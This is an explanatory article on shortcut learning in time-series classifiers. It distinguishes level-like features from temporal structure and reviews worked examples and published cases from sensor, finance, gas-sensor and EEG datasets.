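# Shortcut learning in sequence classifiers and its detection via feature ablation

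## Sequence classifiers, shortcuts and a worked example

A sequence classifier is a model that takes a series of ordered measurements and returns one of a fixed set of labels. It might use prices to return a forecast, heartbeats to return a diagnosis, or motion sensor readings to return the name of an activity. Each input to the model is called a window and has a fixed number of time steps. Each quantity measured at every step is called a channel. Researchers call the task time series classification. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) treats the order of the values as fundamental to the task, because neighbouring values depend on each other in a way that the columns of an ordinary table need not.

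A model can still score well on such data without using the order. Every window also has an average height and a spread, and if these differ between the classes, they may be enough to predict the label correctly. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether a model uses the order.

Price prediction on an electronic exchange is a typical example. Traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and the offers still open make up the limit order book. *DeepLOB* (Zhang, Zohren and Roberts, 2018) trained a neural network to predict price movements from this book. *Event History Over Scale* (Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues, 2026) ran the same network as a baseline on windows of 100 successive snapshots of the book. Each snapshot held 40 values, the price and volume at each of the ten best buying and ten best selling levels, so a window had 100 steps and 40 channels. It covered about four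 and a half seconds of trading in Apple shares. Schaurecker and colleagues labelled each window up, flat or down by comparing the average price over the latest ten steps with the average over ten steps that end a set distance in the future. A window was flat if the change was no more than half the average absolute change.

The sensor example comes from activity recognition. In *More Features Are Not More Evidence*, Konak (2026) cuts recordings from watches and phones into five-second windows. Each window has 100 time steps and three channels, one per accelerometer axis. In the largest of the three datasets, 51 people wore a smartwatch, and the classifier assigns each window to one of 18 activities.

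### The main kinds of model

A recurrent network goes through the window one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. The common version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), uses learned gates to control how much of the old summary it keeps at each step, and computes the label from the final summary (Sunil and Balasingam, 2026, *An Objective Performance Evaluation of the LSTM Networks in Time Series Classification*). A convolutional network slides short learned filters along the window, so that each filter responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs, and then pools the responses. DeepLOB combines convolutional and LSTM layers.

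A transformer recomputes each step as a weighted mixture of other steps, with weights that depend on what those steps contain. The mixture does not reflect the order of the steps, so designers usually add a code for each step's position. Schaurecker and colleagues do this in their own small transformer, which has 7,203 parameters and takes the last 128 messages sent to the exchange as input.

Feature-based methods first turn the window into a list of numbers by a fixed recipe, then train a simple classifier on the list. MiniRocket, introduced in *MINIROCKET* (Dempster, Schmidt and Webb, 2020), passes the window through a small fixed set of convolutional filters. It keeps only the proportion of values above zero from their output, as *MultiRocket* (2021) explains, and gives these proportions to a linear classifier. Dempster and colleagues could train and test it in under ten minutes on 109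 datasets from the UCR archive, the standard collection of 128 single-channel datasets on which researchers compare classifiers. Another method, catch22, computes 22 descriptive statistics selected from a library of more than 7,700. According to *Bake off redux* (2023), the selection began by discarding every statistic sensitive to the mean and variance of the series, so a catch22 classifier has little information about the series' level.

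### Why held-out accuracy does not identify the cue

Developers usually test a classifier by its held-out accuracy, the share of windows kept out of training that it labels correctly. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training windows, but it does not show which property of a window led the model to the correct label. If the training and test windows come from the same source, a cue that correlates with the label in one set also correlates with it in the other, so a model that relies on the cue does well on both.

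A classifier can reach fairly high accuracy without using any cue. In the electricity market that Schaurecker and colleagues studied, about 70 percent of the training windows at the shortest forecast distance are labeled flat, and the test windows have a similar share. A rule that always predicts flat would therefore be right about 70 percent of the time. They instead report macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, however rare, and on which the same rule scores only about 0.26. Macro-F1 can thus reveal a rule that ignores its input, but it cannot distinguish between two rules that both predict well.

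Test scores also depend on how the data is split. Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, evaluated a network with convolutional and recurrent layers on two collections of phone recordings. The study compared a split that kept all of a person's windows on the same side with one that assigned windows at random, so that the same people appeared in both training and testing. Random splitting raised macro-F1 by 0.033 on the first collection (30 people, six activities) and by 0.093 on the second (89 people, 18 activities). The network probably learned something about how particular people move or carry their phones, which helps only when those people appear again in the test set. But this is an inference from the gap between two scores, which isn't enough to identify what the network learned.

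*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in general terms and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging test conditions. In one example, a simple network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same sort, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved to other corners, because it had learned their location rather than their appearance. At least three rules fit the original pictures. A classifier could use shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Separating these rules takes a test that breaks one of the unintended cues and leaves the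 intended one in place, because all three rules would also fit any further pictures of the same sort.

Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the rule, but many researchers also use it for the cue that the rule depends on. In that second sense, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training and test data but not under the conditions in which the model is meant to work. Those conditions depend on somebody's purpose. Nothing in the star pictures makes shape the right answer and location the wrong one, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

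Shortcut learning is older than neural networks. Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture. The horse was right 89 percent of the time when it could see the questioner and 6 percent when it could not.

Sequence classifiers also learn shortcuts, at least when someone plants one in the training data. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, added a small spike at the first time step of every training window in one of two classes and left the test windows unchanged. On GunPoint, a motion dataset from the UCR archive, the test accuracy of a convolutional network (a ResNet) fell from 90 percent to 49 percent, about chance level. Of the 40 datasets they tried, 24 showed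 a clear effect. The drop was visible only because the test windows had no spike. If the same spike had marked the same class in the test set, the network would presumably have scored very well, and its accuracy would not have revealed that it relied on the spike. The experiment does not show how often real datasets contain a cue like this.

### Two classes and three classifiers

Synthetic data let researchers know which cues predict the label, which nobody knows for certain with real recordings. Sunil and Balasingam generated both of their classes from known random processes that differ only in their noise, so they could calculate the best achievable accuracy and measure how far an LSTM fell short of it. A simpler pair of classes can show how two different cues can produce nearly the same score.

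Every window has one channel and 100 steps, the two classes are equally common, and the values have variance 1 in both. In class A the mean is 0, and each value is half the previous one plus fresh noise:

xₜ = 0.5 xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

This is a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5. The noise e has variance 0.75, which keeps the variance of x at 1. In class B the values are independent and have mean 1. Class B is therefore higher on average, while class A is smoother because neighbouring values tend to resemble each other. Shuffling the steps removes the difference in smoothness but preserves the difference in mean.

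The lag-1 autocorrelation r measures the smoothness. *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series* gives the usual formula, in which x̄ is the mean of the window:

r = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊₁ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

The formula subtracts the window mean x̄, so adding a constant to every value does not change r. In long windows, r would approach 0.5 for class A and 0 for class B.

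Three classifiers can now attempt the task. None of them involves any training, so there is no doubt about what each one uses.

- The level classifier answers B if the window mean is above 0.5.
- The order classifier answers B if r is below 0.25.
- The combined classifier adds two scores, (mean − 0.5)/0.5 and (0.25 − r)/0.25, and answers B if the sum is positive.

The sum in the third rule simplifies to 2 × mean − 4r, so the combined classifier outputs B whenever the mean is more than twice r.

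How often each is right depends on how much the mean and r vary from window to window, that is, on their standard errors. For the mean of class B this is 1/√100, or 0.10. The threshold lies 0.5 below the class mean, which is five standard errors, and fewer than one window in a million falls on the wrong side. The mean of class A is less steady, because 100 values that resemble their neighbours carry less information than 100 independent ones. *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) derives the exact variance for n steps, coefficient φ and noise variance s²:

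Var(x̄) = s² / (n(1 − φ)²) × [1 − 2φ(1 − φⁿ) / (n(1 − φ²))]

With s² = 0.75, φ = 0.5 and n = 100, this comes to 0.0296, which gives a standard error of 0.17. The threshold is 2.9 standard errors away, so about 0.2 percent of class A windows cross it. Averaged over the two classes, the level classifier is right 99.9 percent of the time.

For r in class A, the simulation study's formula gives a standard error of √(0.75/99), or 0.087. For independent values, lecture notes from Imperial College London cite a result that M. S. Bartlett published in 1946: r is roughly normal with variance 1/n, so its standard error in class B is 0.10. There is also a small downward bias of (1 + 4φ)/n, which moves the centre of class A from 0.5 to 0.47 and that of class B from 0 to −0.01. Both centres lie about two and a half standard errors from the threshold of 0.25, and about half a percent of the windows in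 each class end up on the wrong side. The order classifier is right about 99.5 percent of the time. (This treats r as normally distributed. At 100 steps it is slightly skewed, so the decimal is soft, but the accuracy stays above 99 percent.)

The combined classifier does better than either one alone. Its sum averages −1.88 in class A, with a standard deviation of 0.49, and 2.04 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Zero is almost four standard deviations from the class A mean and more than four from the class B mean, so errors occur in fewer than one window in 10,000.

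On a test set of 1,000 windows, the level classifier should make about one mistake, the order classifier about five, and the combined classifier most likely none. Someone choosing between the first two by accuracy would pick the level classifier.

Now suppose class B loses its offset, so its mean is 0, like class A's. This could happen if the offset came from a miscalibrated sensor that someone has since recalibrated. Everything else stays the same, including the three rules.

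| Classifier | Accuracy with the offset | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 99.9% | 50% |
| Order | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Combined | over 99.9% | 77% |

The level classifier's accuracy drops to 50 percent because it now labels almost every window A, which is right for class A and wrong for class B. The order classifier is unaffected because r does not depend on the offset. The offset was a shortcut if the task was to recognise smoothness, but classifying by offset is sound if class B really does have a higher level wherever the model will be used.

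The combined classifier's accuracy falls in between. It still classifies almost all class A windows correctly, but it gets only about 54 percent of class B right, even though the order score alone would still identify nearly all of class B. In class B, the level score now averages −1 and the order score +1.04, so the two nearly cancel and small random variations between windows determine the result.

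## Level-like features and temporal structure

In the worked example, shuffling the steps preserves the difference in mean but not the difference in smoothness. This suggests a general test. A feature f is level-like if, for every window of T steps and every reordering π of those steps,

f(x_π(1), x_π(2), …, x_π(T)) = f(x₁, x₂, …, x_T)

Temporal structure is any property of a window that at least one reordering of its time steps would change. When a window has several channels, a reordering moves whole time steps, so values measured at the same moment stay together. The correlation between two accelerometer axes is therefore also level-like.

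The name "level-like" is slightly loose, since the standard deviation, median, maximum and share of values above zero all pass the test, but not all of them describe how high the values in a window are. They pass because they can be computed from a sorted list of the values. This is true of every level-like feature, because sorting is a reordering and so leaves the feature unchanged. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (Henderson and Fulcher, 2026) similarly divides time series into the distribution of the values and their order. *Beyond Mean Frametime* (Thäns and Latoschik, 2026) illustrates the division with four traces of the kind a virtual-reality system produces when it times each frame. The traces contain identical values, so they have the same histogram, mean and standard deviation, but the values arrive in bursts in some traces and oscillate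 in others.

The test sorts features but doesn't establish what happened during the window, because an event that unfolds in time often changes the histogram too. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, generated windows of 128 steps from the same kind of autoregression as class A. They left some windows unchanged and gave the others a jump in the mean halfway through, a change in the noise variance halfway through, or a linear trend. A simple classifier that used only summary statistics told the four kinds apart almost perfectly when the changes were large, which makes sense because a jump produces two clusters of values and a trend spreads them out. As the changes got weaker, its accuracy fell faster than that of two large pretrained models, Chronos2 and MOMENT.

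Smoothness can affect level-like features in the same way. If the noise in class A had variance 1 instead of 0.75, the values would have variance 1/(1 − 0.5²), or 1.33, and the standard deviation alone would give some information about the class. The example prevents this by keeping the variance of the values at 1.

### Position-locked values, drift and trend

Some of what counts as temporal structure under this definition has little to do with one value following another. Suppose step 37 is high in one class and low in the other. Shuffling a window moves that value elsewhere, so x₃₇ is not a level-like feature. But a model can use it without using the order of the steps. Each step acts like a column in a table, where the order of the columns doesn't matter as long as it is the same for every row. A position-locked value is one that is informative because it always occurs at the same step.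 The spike that Ibarra and colleagues planted at the first time step is an example. The UCR archive also contains spectra, in which each position is a wavelength of light and there is no time axis.

The last value, which in a window of prices is the most recent price, is a special case. A model that only compares it with a fixed threshold uses just one column. A model that compares it with the window mean combines a position-locked value with a level-like one.

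Trend and slow drift depend on order, but only coarsely. The slope of the straight line that best fits a window is

b = Σ (t − t̄) xₜ / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average step number. For 100 steps the denominator is 83,325, so swapping two neighbouring values changes the slope by their difference divided by 83,325, which is next to nothing. Even swapping every pair (step 1 with step 2, step 3 with step 4 and so on) barely moves it. The same swaps reduce the autocorrelation of class A from 0.5 to about 0.31, because half of the new neighbours were originally three steps apart and correlate at only 0.5³. A classifier that relies on the trend would hardly notice this, and one that relies on smoothness would.

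The slope is also a weighted sum of the columns, with a fixed weight for each step, so a linear model that treats the window as a row in a table can calculate it exactly.

Trend is still legitimate evidence for classifying a series. Henderson and Fulcher compared six software libraries that turn a series into a list of descriptive features. On SyntheticControl, a simulated dataset whose classes differ in trend, five of them averaged 98.1 percent accuracy, while the sixth, Kats, reached 65.7 percent. Kats records how well a straight line fits but leaves out the slope, so it cannot distinguish a rise from a fall. On TwoPatterns, where the four classes differ in whether each of two jumps goes up or down, Kats scored 55.1 percent against an average of 87.8 percent for the others. Some of the other libraries did better by using the slope, and others by using the average of (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)³, which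 is far from zero when rises and falls differ in sharpness and changes sign if the series is reversed.

### Prices and returns

Whether a feature is level-like also depends on how the data represents the quantity. A window of five prices, such as 100, 102, 101, 104 and 103, can also be recorded as an opening price of 100 followed by four returns, the step-to-step changes of +2, −1, +3 and −1. Either version can be recovered from the other. The table shows the effect on three quantities of reordering the prices, and of reordering the returns and then rebuilding the prices from 100. Volatility here is the standard deviation of the returns.

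| | Original | Prices reordered | Returns reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 100, 102, 101, 104, 103 | 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 | 100, 99, 102, 101, 103 |
| Returns | +2, −1, +3, −1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, +3, −1, +2 |
| Net change | +3 | +4 | +3 |
| Volatility | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Mean price | 102 | 102 | 101 |

The net change is the last price minus the first, so it depends on the order of the prices. In returns it is a plain sum, and a sum has no order. Volatility behaves the same way. Sorting the prices makes every return equal and reduces the volatility to zero, while reordering the returns leaves it at 1.79. The mean price does the opposite. It is level-like in prices, but in returns it depends on whether the gains come early or late. (Percentage returns multiply instead of adding, but a product has no order either.)

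The claim that a classifier ignores order is incomplete unless it specifies which sequence's order is ignored. If a model receives returns and uses only their sum and spread, it still has information about how far the price moved and how much it fluctuated along the way, and many people would call both temporal. Neither can be recovered by a model that receives prices and uses only their mean and spread.

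A level-like feature can also reflect temporal order when its input already combines several steps. The numerator of r is a sum over pairs of neighbouring values. If each time step carried the following value as a second channel, shuffling the steps would not change that sum, so a level-like feature of the two channels could measure smoothness. Similarly, MiniRocket's share of filter outputs above zero is level-like with respect to the outputs, but it still reflects the order of steps in the original window because each output combines values from several of them.

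### What z-normalisation removes

The usual way to take level out of a dataset is z-normalisation, which rescales each window to mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

zₜ = (xₜ − x̄) / s

where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that window. In the worked example this erases the offset of class B. It does nothing to r, which is unaffected by rescaling as well as by shifts, so the three classifiers end up with the accuracies they had when class B lost its offset.

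Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, explain z-normalisation with GunPoint, a dataset in which a camera tracks an actor's hand as it draws a gun or just points. The absolute height of the hand would help a classifier a little. But if the camera zoomed in for later recordings, or the actors stood closer, or one of them wore high heels, a classifier that used raw height would do much worse, while one trained on z-normalised windows would not be affected. They accept that normalising is sometimes a mistake, but believe such cases are very rare. The next section covers how to identify them.

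Z-normalisation has this effect only when it uses each window's own mean and standard deviation. Rescaling a whole dataset by one shared mean and standard deviation, a common first step before training, preserves the differences between windows.

Z-normalisation removes only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. It leaves the rest of the distribution alone, including its skew and how far the extremes lie from the centre. Henderson and Fulcher z-normalised every series in 124 problems from the archive and then described each series by 101 quantiles, which are evenly spaced points in its sorted list of values. Quantiles contain no information about the order of values in time, yet they beat all six feature libraries on four problems (PigArtPressure, OliveOil, EthanolLevel and Meat). The last three are collections of spectra, which have no temporal structure. The result is more surprising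 for PigArtPressure, which consists of blood-pressure recordings in 52 classes.

Feature sets that ignore mean and variance can still include level-like features. Thäns and Latoschik's list of the 22 features in catch22 includes two that locate the most common values in the z-normalised histogram. Both are level-like, so a good catch22 score is not quite proof that a classifier used the order of the values.

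Z-normalisation is still useful for checking whether a model responds only to the spread of the values. Choi and colleagues raised the autoregression coefficient in their synthetic windows step by step, which makes neighbouring values more alike but also increases the overall spread. The pretrained models' internal representations shifted steadily as the coefficient rose. They shifted in the same way after z-normalisation, so the change in spread could not fully explain the shift.

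### How far the mean and standard deviation go

Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023), in *Never a Dull Moment*, tested a very simple level-like classifier on all 128 datasets in the archive. They reduced each series to its mean and standard deviation and fitted a linear classifier to those two numbers, using 30 splits into training and test data. The classifier beat chance on 69 datasets.

A classifier that sees only the mean and standard deviation of each window should do no better than chance on a properly z-normalised dataset, because every window has the same values. According to the archive's notes (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018, *UCR Time Series Classification Archive*), 85 older datasets are z-normalised and the 43 added in 2018 were left as their donors supplied them. At least 26 of the 69 datasets on which the classifier beat chance must therefore come from the older group. Henderson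 and colleagues conclude that the normalisation is inconsistent. Henderson and Fulcher note that ECG200, a heartbeat dataset, was normalised so badly that the sum of the squared values separates its classes perfectly. Unequal class sizes might explain some of the other results if chance means one divided by the number of classes, because always giving the most common label would then be enough to beat it.

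The classifier made no errors on two datasets. One of them, InsectEPGRegularTrain, records the voltage in a circuit that connects an insect to its food. Each of the three classes has its own typical voltage, so the mean is enough to separate them. In the archive's published results, a standard method that matches each test window to the most similar training window, allowing for stretching in time, got 17 percent wrong on this dataset.

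The other is GunPointOldVersusYoung, which gives the horizontal position of an actor's hand in each video frame. The windows labelled young have a lower mean and less variation. Henderson and colleagues attribute this to a shorter actor with a shorter arm, but a camera at a different distance could produce the same pattern. The mean and standard deviation alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

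Adding the 22 catch22 features to the mean and standard deviation raised accuracy by an average of 33.7 percentage points across the 124 datasets where the comparison was possible. So for most of the archive, the mean and standard deviation alone are a poor substitute for a fuller description. On 45 datasets, the difference was not statistically significant, but some test sets in the archive have only a few dozen windows, so a real improvement could go undetected. The 45 would also include any dataset on which both classifiers did badly.

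The mean and standard deviation can also work well on medical data. Henderson and colleagues describe a well-known set of brain recordings on which researchers had tried wavelets and multi-layer neural networks to distinguish epileptic activity from that of people resting with their eyes open. The standard deviation alone completely separates the two groups of recordings.

They also ran a comparison of their own, on brain scans of 48 people with schizophrenia and 118 without. Each scan gave 152 measurements over time for each of 82 brain regions. A linear classifier using the mean and standard deviation of each region scored 67.5 percent, where guessing would score 50. Adding catch22 lowered the score to 63.6 percent. The larger model had 1,968 inputs and only 166 people to learn from, and under those conditions extra inputs can lower the score even if some of them are informative. The drop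 therefore doesn't show that the order of the measurements carries no information about schizophrenia. The two groups also differed in age and sex, so it isn't certain that the 67.5 percent reflects schizophrenia itself.

In other data, the mean and standard deviation can show almost no difference between classes. Thäns and Latoschik compared frame timings from 5.3 million sessions of a virtual-reality game, grouped by headset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical difference between two headsets was 0.001 using only the mean and standard deviation, and 0.044 using catch22. Among sessions with the same song, difficulty and settings, the figures rose to 0.059 and 0.129. Differences between songs had apparently hidden most of the differences between headsets in mean and standard deviation.

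### Treating each time step as a column

A second kind of baseline keeps each value's position but ignores which positions are neighbours. In *Back to Basics*, Dhariyal, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023) gave each time step its own column and trained three linear models and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) on the resulting tables. They compared these with MiniRocket and two closely related methods. The best table model matched or beat the best of those three methods on about 19 percent of 109 single-channel datasets, came within ten percentage points on another 31 percent, and fell further behind on the remaining half. On 25 datasets with several channels, the corresponding shares were 28, 28 and 44 percent.

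On average, the time-series methods score clearly higher, with 0.86 for MultiRocket against 0.74 for the random forest, but the results differ widely between datasets. On EthanolLevel, one of the sets of spectra, a linear table model scored 0.91 and the best time-series method 0.62. On CricketX, which records an umpire's hand signals, the random forest scored 0.55 and Rocket 0.82.

Dhariyal and colleagues take the 19 percent as a sign that those datasets contain only weak temporal patterns, and question whether they belong in a time-series benchmark. This is convincing for the spectra but goes a little too far for the other datasets. A table model has no information that step 38 follows step 37, but it does receive the value at each step, so it can use a trend or a jump that always occurs in the same place. Its success shows that values at fixed positions are enough to predict the label.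 A model given only the sorted values has much less information, because sorting removes the step at which each value occurred.

The blood-pressure data shows how different the two baselines are. On the three datasets of this type, including PigArtPressure, the table models averaged between 0.05 and 0.16, while MiniRocket averaged 0.94. Yet quantiles beat every feature library on PigArtPressure, as they did on three other problems. The likely reason for both results is that the pulse starts at a different point in each window, which changes what each column means but leaves the distribution of pressures much the same.

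More recent table models have narrowed the gap. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, takes a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. O'Rourke, Trisovic and Bertsimas (2026), in *RocketPFN*, gave version 2.5 the raw values of 90 datasets from the archive, one column per time step. TabPFN averaged 0.847, against 0.900 for HIVE-COTE 2.0, a combination of four time-series classifiers that has long been among the most accurate on the archive. TabPFN shuffles the columns internally, so it reached that score with no information about which steps were neighbours. It could also have used differences in level wherever the raw values were not z-normalised.

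Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks*, tested the newer version 3 on handwritten digits, on small photographs, and on telling French words from German ones. In some cases it performed nearly as well as methods designed for the task, again without any information about how the columns were arranged.

Treating each time step as a separate column fails when the informative pattern can appear anywhere in the window. In ShapeletSim, a simulated dataset in the archive, every window is random noise, and windows in one of the two classes also contain a short triangular pulse at a random position. A person can spot the pulse at a glance, but O'Rourke and colleagues found that TabPFN was right only about half the time, no better than guessing. When they passed the same windows through 1,000 random convolutional filters, which respond to a pulse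 wherever it occurs, and gave TabPFN the filter summaries instead of the raw values, it classified nearly every window correctly.

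## When relying on level is a shortcut

Z-normalisation removes the level of a window whether or not the level was useful, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether to keep it. The data alone cannot settle this. In the worked example, the offset of class B might be a real property of class B or the product of a miscalibrated sensor, and the training windows would look the same in both cases. Calling the offset a shortcut therefore takes an argument, which has three premises:

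1. The cue predicts the label in the training and test data.
2. It does so because of how somebody collected or labelled the data.
3. It will not predict the label where the model is meant to work.

If all three are true, a model that relies on the cue will do worse in use than its test score suggests.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. Checking whether a cue predicts the label requires only the data, since one can train a classifier on that cue alone. Finding out why it does requires records of how the data were produced, such as the order of the recordings or the rule that produced the labels. (The rule alone can create the link, for example when someone computes the labels from the model's inputs.) Whether the link will hold in use is a prediction that depends on what the model is for.

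The origin of a link between level and class matters mainly as evidence about whether the link will last. A link created by how the data were collected can survive if users keep collecting data the same way. For example, if a factory never recalibrates its faulty sensor, the offset will keep identifying class B. A link can also break even if the data were collected properly. If a share was cheap in a calm year and expensive in a turbulent one, its price predicts turbulence in those two years but perhaps not in any later year.

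Relying on level is reasonable when the model will be used under the same conditions as those in the data. The level helps predict the labels, and discarding information tends to lower accuracy. If each class in the insect dataset InsectEPGRegularTrain always has its own typical voltage, for example, there is no reason to discard the voltage. But a test score measures prediction only under the conditions of the test set, so it isn't evidence that the level will still predict the labels under other conditions.

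The opposite mistake is to call every cue a shortcut, since any cue would fail under some imaginable condition. Calling a cue a shortcut is informative only if the critic names a condition that would break the link between the cue and the label, and gives a reason to expect that condition when the classifier is used.

### Gravity and posture

Posture is a case in which level is the right thing to use. An accelerometer at rest measures gravity, and each of its three axes picks up a share that depends on the angle θ between that axis and the vertical. For a person who is keeping still, the mean of a channel is roughly

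x̄ = g cos θ

where g is 9.8 m/s². Suppose a device on the chest has an axis that points upwards when the wearer stands. That channel averages 9.8 when the wearer is standing and about 0 when the wearer is lying down, so a threshold of 4.9 separates the two. The order of the values adds almost nothing, because a still person produces nearly constant readings. Z-normalisation would erase the mean and stretch what was left, mostly sensor noise, to a standard deviation of 1. This is one of the exceptions that Dau and colleagues allowed for when they recommended normalising.

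Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the channel means contribute in *Gravity-Aware Hierarchical Routing for Lightweight SensorLLM on Human Activity Recognition*. They used MHealth, a dataset of 12 activities, and a small language model connected to an encoder for sensor signals. The original model's F1 score averaged 96.0 on the nine activities that involve movement, but 71.8 on standing, sitting and lying. When they replaced its final layer with one that also received the mean and standard deviation of each channel, the average for the three still postures rose to 96.1, while the scores for the other nine activities barely changed.

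The gain depended on the means. When Li and colleagues withheld them and kept the standard deviations, macro-F1 over all 12 activities fell from 96.4 to 88.4, slightly below the original model's 90.0. They chose the best version of each model on the same windows they used for the final scores, so all these figures are probably a little too high. But this affects every model and is unlikely to explain an eight-point gap.

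The same means become a shortcut if people wear the device at another angle. If the chest device is turned by 90 degrees so that the axis points sideways, the axis is horizontal whether the wearer stands or lies on their back. The channel then averages about 0 in both postures, and the threshold rule labels both as lying. With a 30-degree turn, a standing wearer still produces a mean of 8.5, and the rule fails only at 60 degrees, where the mean reaches 4.9.

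Gravity affects a tilted sensor axis the same way everywhere, but which axis separates the postures depends on how people wear the device. A classifier can rely on each axis's mean when the device is a chest strap that fits only one way, but it can't use the means this simply when the device is a phone, which may lie in a pocket at any angle.

### Drift in a gas-sensor dataset

Metal-oxide sensors change electrical resistance when exposed to gases, and an array of different sensors can help identify a gas. Their readings in clean air also drift over time as their surfaces age or retain traces of earlier gases. In 2013, Alexander Vergara and colleagues released 18,000 wind-tunnel recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months with 72 of these sensors. Each recording lasts 260 seconds, and the gas enters the tunnel after 20 seconds.

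Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, worked out the order of the recordings from the times in their file names. The gases were recorded in batches, often several weeks apart, and never alternated from one recording to the next, although the original description could be read as saying that the order was random. Each gas therefore tended to have its own typical resting level, set by how far the sensors had drifted when it was recorded.

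To measure how much this revealed, Dennler and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the first tenth of a second of each recording, almost 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel. It identified the right gas in 94.3 percent of the held-out recordings, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Nobody who uses a gas detector can expect its clean-air reading to reveal which gas will arrive, so all three premises hold.

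The standard remedy is to subtract the reading at the start of each recording. This reduced accuracy at the start to chance, since every recording then begins at zero. But five seconds in, still without any gas, the classifier was clearly above chance, and by 35 seconds it was right about 80 percent of the time. The sensors also drifted within each recording, and this short-term drift differed between batches. Subtracting the starting level removed one shortcut but left this drift as another, which depends on the order of the values rather than their level.

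To get data with as little drift as possible, they then kept three gases recorded close together in time, left out the sensor that drifted most and switched to a less affected position in the tunnel. With the starting level subtracted, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33 percent until the gas was released and then rose to slightly above 60 percent, as it should for a classifier that responds to the gas. Higher accuracy may be possible, because the sensors at that position were off to the side of the gas plume and probably received less of it.

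At least 17 publications had used the dataset to test methods of identifying gases, and Dennler and colleagues concluded that many, if not all, had overestimated their accuracy. Jordi Fonollosa, who helped create the dataset, co-wrote the critique. Dennler and colleagues also point out that the dataset is still good for other purposes. Several studies use its rapid fluctuations to estimate the distance to a gas source, and these estimates do not depend on which gas it was.

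One of the 17 was Imam and Cleland (2019), *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*. They presented an odour-learning algorithm based on the brain's olfactory bulb and ran it on Loihi, an experimental Intel chip. Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2023) repeated parts of the study in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*. The algorithm seemed to recognise toluene from readings taken 90 seconds into a recording, but it did equally well with readings from 15 seconds, before the gas was released.

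Another problem with the test was that Imam and Cleland had mostly used the algorithm's own training recordings, with 60 percent of the values corrupted by noise. When Dennler and colleagues used a different recording of the same gas, the algorithm failed to recognise the gas. Eight lines of code that stored the training recordings and looked for the closest match did at least as well as the algorithm on the original test.

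### Slow drift in brain recordings

A similar problem led to a longer dispute in electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. In 2017, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at from about half a second of EEG. Its accuracy was 82.9 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for chance. Six people had each seen 50 images of each kind, one after another in a single block. The training and test sets both contained EEG segments from every block.

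Scalp voltages drift over minutes, so the drift is nearly constant within half a second and appears in each channel as a level. That level can reveal which block a window came from. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), a different group from the one that studied posture, argued in *Training on the test set?* that the network had learned to recognise the blocks.

They first shortened the windows. With the original data and type of network, a single time step from a random moment in each window was enough for 92.9 percent accuracy. A single time step has no order, so the network could not have been using the way the brain's response unfolds after an image appears.

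Li and colleagues then made new recordings with one person, using the same images. A linear classifier identified the kind of object with 100 percent accuracy when the images came in blocks, but with only 2.7 percent accuracy, about chance, when images of different kinds were mixed at random. Finally, they gave each run of 50 images in the randomly ordered recordings its own arbitrary label, although each run contained many kinds of object. The same classifier predicted these labels with 100 percent accuracy, so the block alone was enough to produce a near-perfect score.

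They also tested the classifiers on original data from people who were not in the training set, and accuracy fell to chance. This is weaker evidence, because brain responses to the same image could differ too much between people for a classifier to transfer.

In the journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues added five more people and found the same broad pattern. They also compared separate recordings of the same person. When the blocks came in the same order both times, a classifier trained on one recording did worse on the other but still beat chance. When the order changed, accuracy fell to chance. The drift seems to follow a partly repeatable course from the start of a session, so a classifier can still exploit it on a test set from a separate recording if the classes come in the same order.

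Spampinato's group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo et al., 2020). They accepted that they had mistakenly used unfiltered data, which let slow drift inflate the original result. But after they filtered out the slow changes, a newer network of theirs still reached about 50 percent accuracy, which they argued reflected real responses to the images.

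Their main evidence came from the ten-second blank screens between blocks. If drift revealed the time of recording, a network trained on the image windows should label each blank as the kind of object shown just before or just after it. Chance on this test is 5 percent, and their four networks scored between 3.8 and 9.1 percent. They also made their own randomly ordered recordings and tried arbitrary block labels. Accuracy was at most 11.4 percent, far below what Li and colleagues had found.

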